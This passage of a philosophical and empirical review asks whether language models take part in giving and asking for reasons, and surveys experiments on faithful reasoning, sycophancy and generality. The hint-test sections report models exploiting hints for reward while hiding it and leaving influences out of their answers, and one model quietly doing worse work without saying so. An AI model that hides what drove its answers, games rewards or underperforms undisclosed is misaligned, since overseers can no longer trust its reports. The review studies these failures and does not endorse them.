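Leighton also holds that language models partly take part in giving and asking for reasons, but argues that the answer depends on which theory of language one starts from. Grice's account excludes models because they lack the right intentions. A theory that grounds meaning in causal contact with things gives a disputed result, because a model has had no contact with Paris, for example, but learned from people who had. Leighton proposes starting from what the theories agree on, which is that language helps people coordinate and that speakers take up what others say, repair misunderstandings and correct mistakes.

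Language models take part in giving and asking for reasons. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan city, including its replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust when something violates them.

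A norm-responsible speaker must also recognise a claim as their own, understand a correction as showing that they were wrong, and bear the consequences. Leighton argues that current models do none of this. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital will accept the correction to Canberra, but may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, since a model may argue for one side of a dilemma today and the other tomorrow without any pressure to reconcile them. Giving the model a memory would let it retrieve its earlier statements, but wouldn't by itself bind it to them.

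The Sydney example shows that a model's commitments don't last, but the model may still have had commitments during the conversation. A person with severe amnesia can defend a claim, accept a refutation and forget the exchange by the evening, and friends would still say that the person had made the claim and withdrawn it.

The example also leaves unclear whose score to keep. If the same frozen weights produce the answer that a sacrifice is sound for one user and that it fails for another, this could be one speaker with contradictory commitments or two short-lived speakers who disagree. This problem rarely arises with humans, because each body usually has one lasting speaker. Leighton's argument assumes that a single speaker persists across conversations, which someone who counts each conversation as a separate speaker could reject.

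Leighton is inconsistent about whether the gap is permanent. Leighton first says that better training can't close it, because it is part of the difference between a tool and an agent, but later says that the analysis covers only current systems and makes no claim about what artificial systems could ever do. The later, more cautious position is easier to defend, since the examples all concern memory and consistency, which developers can change.

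Inferentialism doesn't decide between these positions. Some philosophers consider it the best theory of what the words in a language model's output mean, because the network learns how sentences bear on one another but has no contact with the things they describe. Even if they are right about the words, it doesn't follow that the model is committed to what the words imply. "The knight is pinned" has the same consequences in a chess book as in a conversation, although the book isn't committed to them.

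### The case for placing models fully inside

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument starts from ordinary observation and works inwards:

1. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it.
2. Understanding and answering don't occur alone. They belong to a network of capacities that includes beliefs, knowledge, desires and goals.
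3. ChatGPT therefore has the rest of the network as well.

Cappelen and Dever deny that this relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. They treat the observation as evidence in its own right that people can report without a theory of mental states.

Most of the book answers people who reject step 1. One common objection is that a language model is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever call this a fallacy, because being one thing doesn't rule out being another. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A critic could add that next-word prediction fully explains everything the model does. But if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that the model understands them, and if it excludes understanding, the critic has assumed what needed proving.

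Cappelen and Dever find another fallacy in arguments from poor performance. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they said, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because humans don't remember what happened 742 days ago. This only partly weakens Leighton's use of the Sydney mistake, because Leighton's complaint is that nothing in the model is bound by the earlier correction.

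Critics also point to things that models supposedly lack, such as a body, a concept of truth or justification for their beliefs. Cappelen and Dever sometimes reverse such arguments. If answering a question requires justified belief, and ChatGPT plainly answers questions, then it has justified beliefs. Sambrotta argues that assertion requires commitment and that models have no commitments, so they don't assert. The same reversal would apply here (inferred). Someone who is surer that models assert things than that they lack commitments can accept the first premise and conclude that models have commitments.

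The reversal depends on how secure the observation is. People also say that a cash machine "refused" their card, and nobody infers that the machine has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to the suggestion that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say ChatGPT understands, and they appeal partly to how people retract loose talk. Someone who says it's three o'clock will usually correct this to two minutes past if pressed. Many users wouldn't retract the claim that ChatGPT understood their question, which is decent evidence that they mean it literally, but they could still be wrong.

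In "Sapience without sentience" (2026), Ryan Simonelli uses Brandom's own framework to defend a similar conclusion. Brandom separates sentience (conscious awareness) from sapience (conceptual understanding). Simonelli argues that having a concept means mastering a word's role in inference, and that training on text could in principle be enough for this. A model could then understand what it writes without being conscious. Sambrotta replies that models lack more than sentience, since they also can't hold the statuses required to take part in reasoning.

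### Whether answerability is a capacity or a status

Fenoglio and Simonelli can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it makes claims. Simonelli thinks making claims depends on a capacity, the mastery of inference, while Fenoglio thinks it depends on a status that exists only within a practice where people hold one another to account.

A person can have the capacity to understand an agreement without the status of someone who is bound by signing it. A bright fifteen-year-old may understand a lease better than her parents do, but the law generally won't hold her to it if she signs. Her father has that status even if he signs the lease without reading it.

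Brandom's work supports both sides. In his theory, commitments and entitlements are statuses that exist because people take certain attitudes to one another. *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence* uses the ideas of status and attitude to argue that human intelligence is distinctive. But a speaker must also be able to undertake commitments and attribute them to others.

Brandom wrote about artificial intelligence directly in the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). His test is whether the ability to use a language breaks down into simpler abilities, as long division breaks down into multiplying, subtracting and following a fixed series of steps. Each simpler ability would have to be one that something could have without being able to talk, and an algorithm would have to combine these abilities into the ability to use a language.

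Brandom doubts that any guaranteed recipe could build the ability to speak from abilities that don't require language, mainly because of how speakers update their beliefs. Someone who learns that a neighbour has sold her car should change a few beliefs and leave nearly all the others alone. The sale also changes countless facts that a speaker has to ignore, such as whether the car's owner has a longer surname than the mayor. Brandom argues that only a language user could consider such facts, so something that doesn't talk can't have the ability to ignore them. He thinks people learn to speak through training, which builds new abilities on old ones without a guaranteed recipe.

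Language models challenge this argument (inferred). Each step in the network is simple arithmetic that a calculator can do, and a program carries out the steps in order. If the whole system updates its claims sensibly, then talking can be broken down into abilities that non-talkers have. The contrast between training and algorithms is also less sharp, because here training produces the algorithm. If the system only appears to update sensibly, Brandom's doubt remains. In both cases the answer depends on what the system can do, which is not part of Fenoglio's positional test.

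STOC 2027, a conference in theoretical computer science, is a practical example of people keeping the status for themselves. Its program committee explains the experimental rules in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026). Authors and reviewers may use AI, but submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee's reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

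Even if a model found a proof for one of these papers and could answer every question about it, the rules would still require a person to explain it, and that person's reputation would suffer if the proof were wrong. This fits Fenoglio's claim that accountability stays with people however capable the model is. But if the committee cared only about status, names on the papers would have been enough. The video is there because the committee also wants the people accountable for a proof to be able to answer questions about it. The rules show that nobody has given models this standing, but they don't show that models couldn't hold it.

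Status alone is a poor guide to who can reason. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South refused to hear enslaved people testify against white defendants. Enslaved people lacked standing in court, but they were as able as anyone to give reasons and recognize bad ones. A theory that placed them outside the practice of giving and asking for reasons because others excluded them would be wrong, since the exclusion did not take away that ability. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people held one another to account and so had a practice of their own. That is true, but the reply depends on what they were able to do.

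The capacity reading is therefore better for ranking intelligence (inferred), because the normative criterion concerns what a system can do. If status decided the matter, the STOC committee could make models more intelligent by voting to accept their explanations, without any change to the models' weights. By contrast, a hundred-dollar bill, which Cappelen and Dever use as an example of something that is more than its cotton and dye, does have its value because people accept it. Responsibility may partly depend on acceptance too, so status still matters for deciding who is responsible when a model's advice goes wrong.

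### The rank each position gives language models (inferred)

Brandom's hierarchy makes the results easier to compare. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) describes three layers in it. Simple performers, such as Brandom's parrot, respond reliably to their surroundings. Rational beings give and ask for reasons. Logical beings can also use words such as "if" and "not" to state which inferences they accept.

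If language models don't take part in giving and asking for reasons, they are simple performers and rank at the bottom with AlphaZero and the parrot. On Fenoglio's version of this view, they stay there however good they become, unless institutions change. Sambrotta allows that future developments may narrow the gap.

On Wolfendale's and Leighton's views, language models rank above every game-playing agent and below an adult human, at a level the hierarchy doesn't include. Of the five conditions, models would partly meet those about consequences, answers and corrections, mostly within a single conversation. They would fail the one about revising their own norms and ends.

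On Cappelen and Dever's view, models are at least rational beings, and their fluent use of "if" and "not" would make them logical beings too. This ranks them with people on most of the conditions, but it is less certain that they meet the last one, being able to question their own goals. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has goals, though a system can have goals without being able to question them.

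## How language models handle reasons in experiments

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be bound by its claims, but researchers can still test what it does when someone asks for its reasons or objects to them. Many experiments bear on the first four of the five conditions. Few of the researchers were thinking of Brandom, so most of these links are inferred. Most of the models tested were smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026.

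### Hints that change an answer

A language model can nearly always give a reason for its answer, but it is harder to establish that this reason led to the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two requirements for the reasoning a model writes before answering. Each step has to matter, so a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion also has to depend on the reasoning.

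To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, when a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When models had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

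Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, and the kind of hint mattered more. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's answer, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

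The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient. Classifying the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate to 82.6%, but with either method, every model sometimes left out the hint.

The models mentioned hints much less often in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. In a keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap, with the hint appearing only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. A keyword search also counts passages where the model mentions a hint only to dismiss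 it, so these figures overstate how often models acknowledge the hint's influence in their reasoning. Still, someone who reads only the answer often misses a consideration that the model wrote in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that the professor favours C might look at the question again, find an argument for C and give only that argument. The professor prompted the search, but the argument may have convinced the student. This could explain some of the omissions. The explanation is less reassuring in Young's test, where every hint pointed to a wrong option, so any argument the model found for that option was bad.

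Models also omit information outside hint tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the drop in quality was associated with ethical doubts.

### Explanations checked against behaviour

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to make a prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11 as returning numbers from 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had misled the model, because "max" suggests an upper limit but wasn't one in this function.

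Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on hint tests absent from their training. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. A model can therefore learn to predict whether changing the names would change its answer without becoming equally good at explaining why it gave that answer (inferred).

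*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning that eight models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question with what they wrote when their answers agreed. The reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. This suggests that much of the reasoning doesn't determine the conclusion, but similarity is a crude measure because one small difference can reverse it. For example, a chess player who analyses a position twice may write nearly the same notes but reach the opposite verdict after noticing a pawn they had overlooked.

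In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 made-up characters. They had created the characters' preferences, so they knew the right explanation for the choices in advance. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos using random weights for ceiling height, floor area and three other features. The training data didn't include these weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature.

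The weights the model reported correlated at 0.54 with those its choices revealed, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, the correlation was 0.10. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74, including for characters not in those examples.

People do somewhat better on similar tasks, though the ranges overlap. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 across its studies. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, cites a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 from earlier research. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it gives no reason to think GPT-4o's reports were wholly different in quality from people's.

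People also give reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and justify the choice on the next page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown the other answer, and praised it as specific and accurate, although it was full of errors.

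The normative criterion can't require perfect knowledge of one's own motives, because people would fail it too (inferred). A speaker can also be answerable for a reason that didn't originally cause the action, as when a chess player makes a move out of habit and justifies it afterwards.

### Keeping track of claims

Wu gave fifteen language models a version of the same swap. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. The researcher then calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

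The models still had their original choice and reasons in their context, while the people had to rely on memory, which may partly explain why the models did far better. When the first reply contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still detected almost every swap.

Models could recall a claim and still abandon it. In another condition, Wu correctly described the model's choice and pressed the model to change it. Across thirteen models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%.

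Tracking commitments also involves noticing when two claims conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested this with documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, and often a model followed the document without noting any disagreement. For Gemini and two open-weight models, the conflict appeared considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Following the document can be the right decision, since it may be newer or better informed, but a good scorekeeper would still mention the conflict.

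The hardest part of scorekeeping in these experiments was working out what still holds after someone withdraws a reason. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) used a very simple task. Three candidates have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and the rule is to pick whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. Candidate B has both priority and the score of 9, so B is the right choice. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. B is still the right choice, now because it has the highest score.

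All ten open-weight models always answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in only 46.7% of the cases where the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 93.1% of those where it should have changed. They tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason. Letting them write a brief explanation first raised their accuracy to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Some of these explanations left the candidate out of the comparison, as if losing priority meant disqualification.

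Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence improved results by only about 3 percentage points on average across four sets of problems. Extra training on the task helped much more, but mostly on the kind of problem the model had practised. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current systems. Park and colleagues didn't test people on the same problems.

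These models would be of little help in analyzing a chess game, where a conclusion can still hold after one of the reasons for it is refuted. For example, White may think a position is won because of an extra pawn and Black's exposed king. If Black shows that the king is safe, the extra pawn may still be enough to win.

### Giving in to unfounded objections

When deciding whether to withdraw a claim, a speaker can mistakenly keep one that has been refuted or drop one that hasn't. Researchers studying language models have concentrated on the second mistake, which they study as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

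*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports typical results. Models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", a question that contains no information about the subject. The rate rose to 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, examined how much a model should change its mind in response to advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given town, then told it another model's answer and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy.

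Bayes' rule gives the correct adjustment. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The new confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the prompt hid the model's first answer and the adviser disagreed, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model about 37% confident in its answer, so it would switch. When the adviser agreed, the model adjusted its confidence by about the right amount.

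The model was less likely to give in to opposing advice when it could see its own earlier answer. It switched in 39.2% of cases when the answer was visible, compared with 85% when the prompt hid it. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, and it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o also stuck too closely to its visible answers and reacted too strongly to disagreement. These experiments don't test how models handle a refutation, because the adviser never gave an argument.

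A challenge that gives no reason can also be useful, because it can make a model recheck its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of their replies. After the challenge, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 1.3 points when the limit was 96 tokens, a change within the margin of error, and rose by 5.7 points when the limit was 1,024.

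Lee derives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy rises whenever it started below

c / (c + k)

With long replies, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones when questioned. At these rates, questioning raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 76%, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to abandon. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so questioning raised its accuracy.

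*Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. This may differ from Lee's results because the study used short factual questions, while many of Lee's can be worked out with some thought. More thinking can help a model work out an answer, but it doesn't help it recall a fact.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Huang and Zhang (2026), *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They ran about 760,000 short conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each conversation had an otherwise identical control without the user's objection, which shows how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

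Models that changed their verdicts under one kind of pressure often changed them little under another. On 240 short moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. The dispute affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts more than the opinion did. Neither affected Claude Opus 5's verdicts.

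Arithmetic problems made it possible to distinguish correcting an error from giving in to pressure. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most of the polite objections, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one conversation, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. Both models changed their answers under pressure, but only Sonnet's behaviour resembles withdrawing a refuted claim (inferred).

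Sonnet 4.6 also responded to the quality of an argument. Huang and Zhang gave it an earlier reply containing a full derivation that was either correct or had a mistake in one step. When a user then disputed the result, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57% or 38% of replies, depending on the wording, and abandoned the correct one in 6% or 4%. The experiment was small, and the results on new problems were less clear. Nine of the eleven models in the study ran with extended reasoning turned off or at a minimum, so they may do better in normal use.

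Whether a model accepts a user's claim seems to depend more on how easily the model can check it than on how hard the user pushes. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always kept to well-established facts under every kind of pressure tested. On puzzles, they accepted the user's answer more often as the number of clues needed to refute it rose. A bad argument can be harder to dismiss than a bare assertion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced performance on probability exercises by 34% when they came with a wrong solution written by another model, compared with 11% and 7% in two other conditions.

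In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants went along with a group's plainly wrong judgement about the length of a line in about a third of trials. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight language models using several designs adapted from research on people and found that the models' behaviour followed the human patterns. The paper treats yielding and resisting as two results of the same process of updating beliefs. This explanation fits the experiments better than a fixed tendency to please.

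### Whether Claude owns its withdrawals

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applied Brandom's standard directly. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to suppose long-term studies had found that the companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health.

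Claude acknowledged the conflict and wrote that it would have to reconsider. It added that a ban would become more defensible if the data showed severe and widespread harm. But it never wrote that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would look like without fully making one. Muhammad also concludes that people use Claude's explanations as tools in their reasoning, but that these explanations are not yet clearly contributions of Claude's own.

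This is a strict reading of one conversation, as Muhammad partly concedes. The studies were also invented for the question, so Claude was arguably right to answer "if the data showed this", as a doctor probably would if a patient mentioned a surprising study. A better test would give Claude real evidence and check whether it still relied on the comfort claim ten messages later.

### Claims stated too strongly

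Making a claim commits a speaker to its consequences, so a careful speaker doesn't claim more than the evidence supports. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measures how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its signs of support, such as a reference to evidence or an appropriate "may". For example, "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory" has modest rhetoric and modest support, while "Without question, sleep loss destroys the brain's capacity to learn" has much more rhetoric and no support.

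The gap was significantly larger in the models' texts than in those of either human group. The models used three-part lists at almost twice the experts' rate. They also used twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without identifying what is uncertain. People asked more than twice as many rhetorical questions as the models did.

Bakhshi connects this to Brandom because a reader may rely on an overstated claim that its author isn't entitled to make. But the method examines wording, so it can't show whether a claim is true or whether there is good evidence for it. The models also had instructions to take a clear position and engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged both the bold phrasing and the empty hesitation.

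Models can also supply evidence that changes people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed. Among those who discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular arguments, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. In a follow-up study, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model not to use facts.

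People treated the model's statements as reasons, and most of them were good reasons. But persuasive statements can be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

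### Proofs as reasons

Language models have produced mathematical proofs of a quality that very few people have ever matched, and these proofs are the strongest evidence that the models can make claims with consequences. A proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, contains no overstatement, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a Lean version. Quanta Magazine reports that a month earlier, 10,000 of the company's AI agents had found that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and Lean confirmed that result too.

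A correct proof can still be a poor explanation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading an OpenAI proof in his own field. The write-up spent many pages on routine preparation, then introduced the crucial idea as if it were obvious. Yuen writes that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding". It gives him good reason to believe the theorem without explaining why it is true in a way that he could use elsewhere.

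People have sometimes explained a model's results themselves. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI. The companion paper doesn't show that the model couldn't have explained the proof itself, and nobody in these cases reports having questioned the model at length about its argument.

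Writing a proof also involves giving other people the credit they deserve. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood notes that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the AI had not credited them. In her view, a person who knew of those results and left them out would be committing malpractice. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the models produced the arguments, while the company's staff helped to prepare and formalize them and are responsible for their correctness.

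### Revising norms and ends

No experiment seems to directly test the fifth condition, revising one's own norms and ends, and the existing studies offer only indirect evidence. Both of these points are inferred.

Muhammad's exchange with Claude comes closest to showing an inability. In another part of their conversation, about AI companions, Muhammad asked Claude to reconsider its view in terms of "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude had relied on the principle that adults should be free to choose their relationships, which applies less strongly if companies manipulate that choice. Claude called for stricter regulation and compared the case to social media, but it didn't revise the principle or explain why it still applied. A person could reasonably take the same position, so the exchange is at most weak evidence.

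Models can change their moral verdicts. In one of Huang and Zhang's scenarios, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 preliminary trials, but judged it wrong after the user expressed the opposite opinion in a single line. Such a change doesn't count as revising a norm, because the user gave no reason for it.

Plunkett and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4o made choices as made-up characters, has a different limit. The model could report that it gave a lot of weight to low ceilings when choosing as Macbeth, but the researchers didn't ask it whether that preference was sensible.

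A proper test would start with a rule the model accepts and an argument that the rule conflicts with something else it accepts. The researcher would check whether the model changes the rule, applies the new version to cases nobody has mentioned, and keeps it when a user objects without giving a reason. A second group of conversations would use a bad argument, which the model ought to reject.

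## Which test better matches the generality seen in practice

The table places four systems under both criteria. All the placements are inferred. The closest published judgments are Legg and Hutter's low ranking of Deep Blue and Negarestani's view that problem-solving ranks below mind.

| System | Reward-based criterion | Normative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen AlphaZero network | Near the bottom (inferred) | Bottom (inferred) |
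| MuZero's learning algorithm | Above any frozen game network (inferred) | Bottom (inferred) |
| Current language model | Probably above both (inferred) | From the bottom to nearly human, depending on the philosopher (inferred) |
| Adult human | Above a frozen game network, but the order against a language model is open (inferred) | Top (inferred) |

A frozen AlphaZero network ranks low under both criteria, so its skill at chess doesn't help us choose between them. The choice depends on three comparisons where the criteria can disagree. Under the reward-based criterion, MuZero's algorithm ranks above the frozen network, and a language model ranks far above both. Under the normative criterion, MuZero's algorithm and the frozen network tie at the bottom, and the language model ties with them if Sambrotta and Fenoglio are right that it takes no part in giving reasons. If Leighton or Wolfendale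 is right, the criteria agree about the language model.

The last comparison is between a language model and a person. The person ranks higher on most readings of the normative criterion, but the reward-based criterion doesn't determine which ranks higher. Finding out which is more general in practice requires a measure of generality independent of both criteria.

### Generality as the shape of a curve

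Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate capability from generality, which the term "general intelligence" usually combines. Capability is how much an agent can do, and generality is how completely it covers the tasks within its reach. A simple assistant that does a wide range of easy tasks would have high generality and low capability.

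To measure both, they sort tasks by difficulty, h, and plot the agent's success rate, ψ(h), at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Generality, Γ, depends on the curve's shape:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

M grows when more of the successes are on difficult tasks. S, the spread, is zero for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, and such an agent has infinite generality.

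Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three agents all have a capability of 5. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, so its M is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. The second solves half the tasks at every level, so its M is 25, its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. The third solves only the tasks harder than 5, so its M is 37.5, its spread is about 7.1 and its generality is about 0.14. If there were equally many tasks at every level, all three would have the same average score.

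Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 programs on a test of continuing letter series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that suited their method but missed simple ones that didn't. In a test of recognising distorted images, humans were the most general of eight groups. Humans and macaques stayed above 0.6 out of 1 on the easiest images, but none of the six neural networks did. In the test where humans and Q-learning had tied, however, the Q-learning agents were more general.

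A frozen chess network would be an extreme version of the letter-series programs (inferred). It solves some very hard tasks but fails at nearly every easy one outside chess.

This measure has a weakness much like the reference machine problem, because someone has to decide what counts as difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one definition of difficulty and a support vector machine, a different sort of classifier, under another.

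The definition of difficulty probably matters even more for language models (inferred). A model can prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet botch a chart that a designer could finish in a morning. If difficulty means human effort, the model's successes are scattered across the whole range of difficulty, so it rates as very capable but not very general. If difficulty means how many other models fail at a task, the same model may look much more general.

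### Common factors and profiles

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which Charles Spearman explained with a common factor, *g*. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) also found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They leave open whether this factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has already learned.

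A common factor describes a group, however, and doesn't measure how general any member is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave mazes of varying difficulty to 496 people. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in their results, yet some individuals were very general. Language models could show a strong common factor without any of them being general (inferred). If the models in a sample differ mostly in size and training budget, their scores on different tests will rise and fall together, even if every model is useless outside language.

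The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, depends on scores moving together in this way. It estimates one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

A single score can hide uneven ability across subjects. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The index also can't compare language models with AlphaZero, which can't take the tests.

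The ADeLe scales keep such differences visible. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales. Most of the scales describe what a question demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Its abilities across the scales help predict which new questions it will answer correctly.

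Some ADeLe scales, including those for critical thinking and for recognising what one doesn't know, overlap with the five conditions. Researchers could use these scales to test whether models that handle reasons better also do better on unrelated tasks (inferred).

### Chollet's definition

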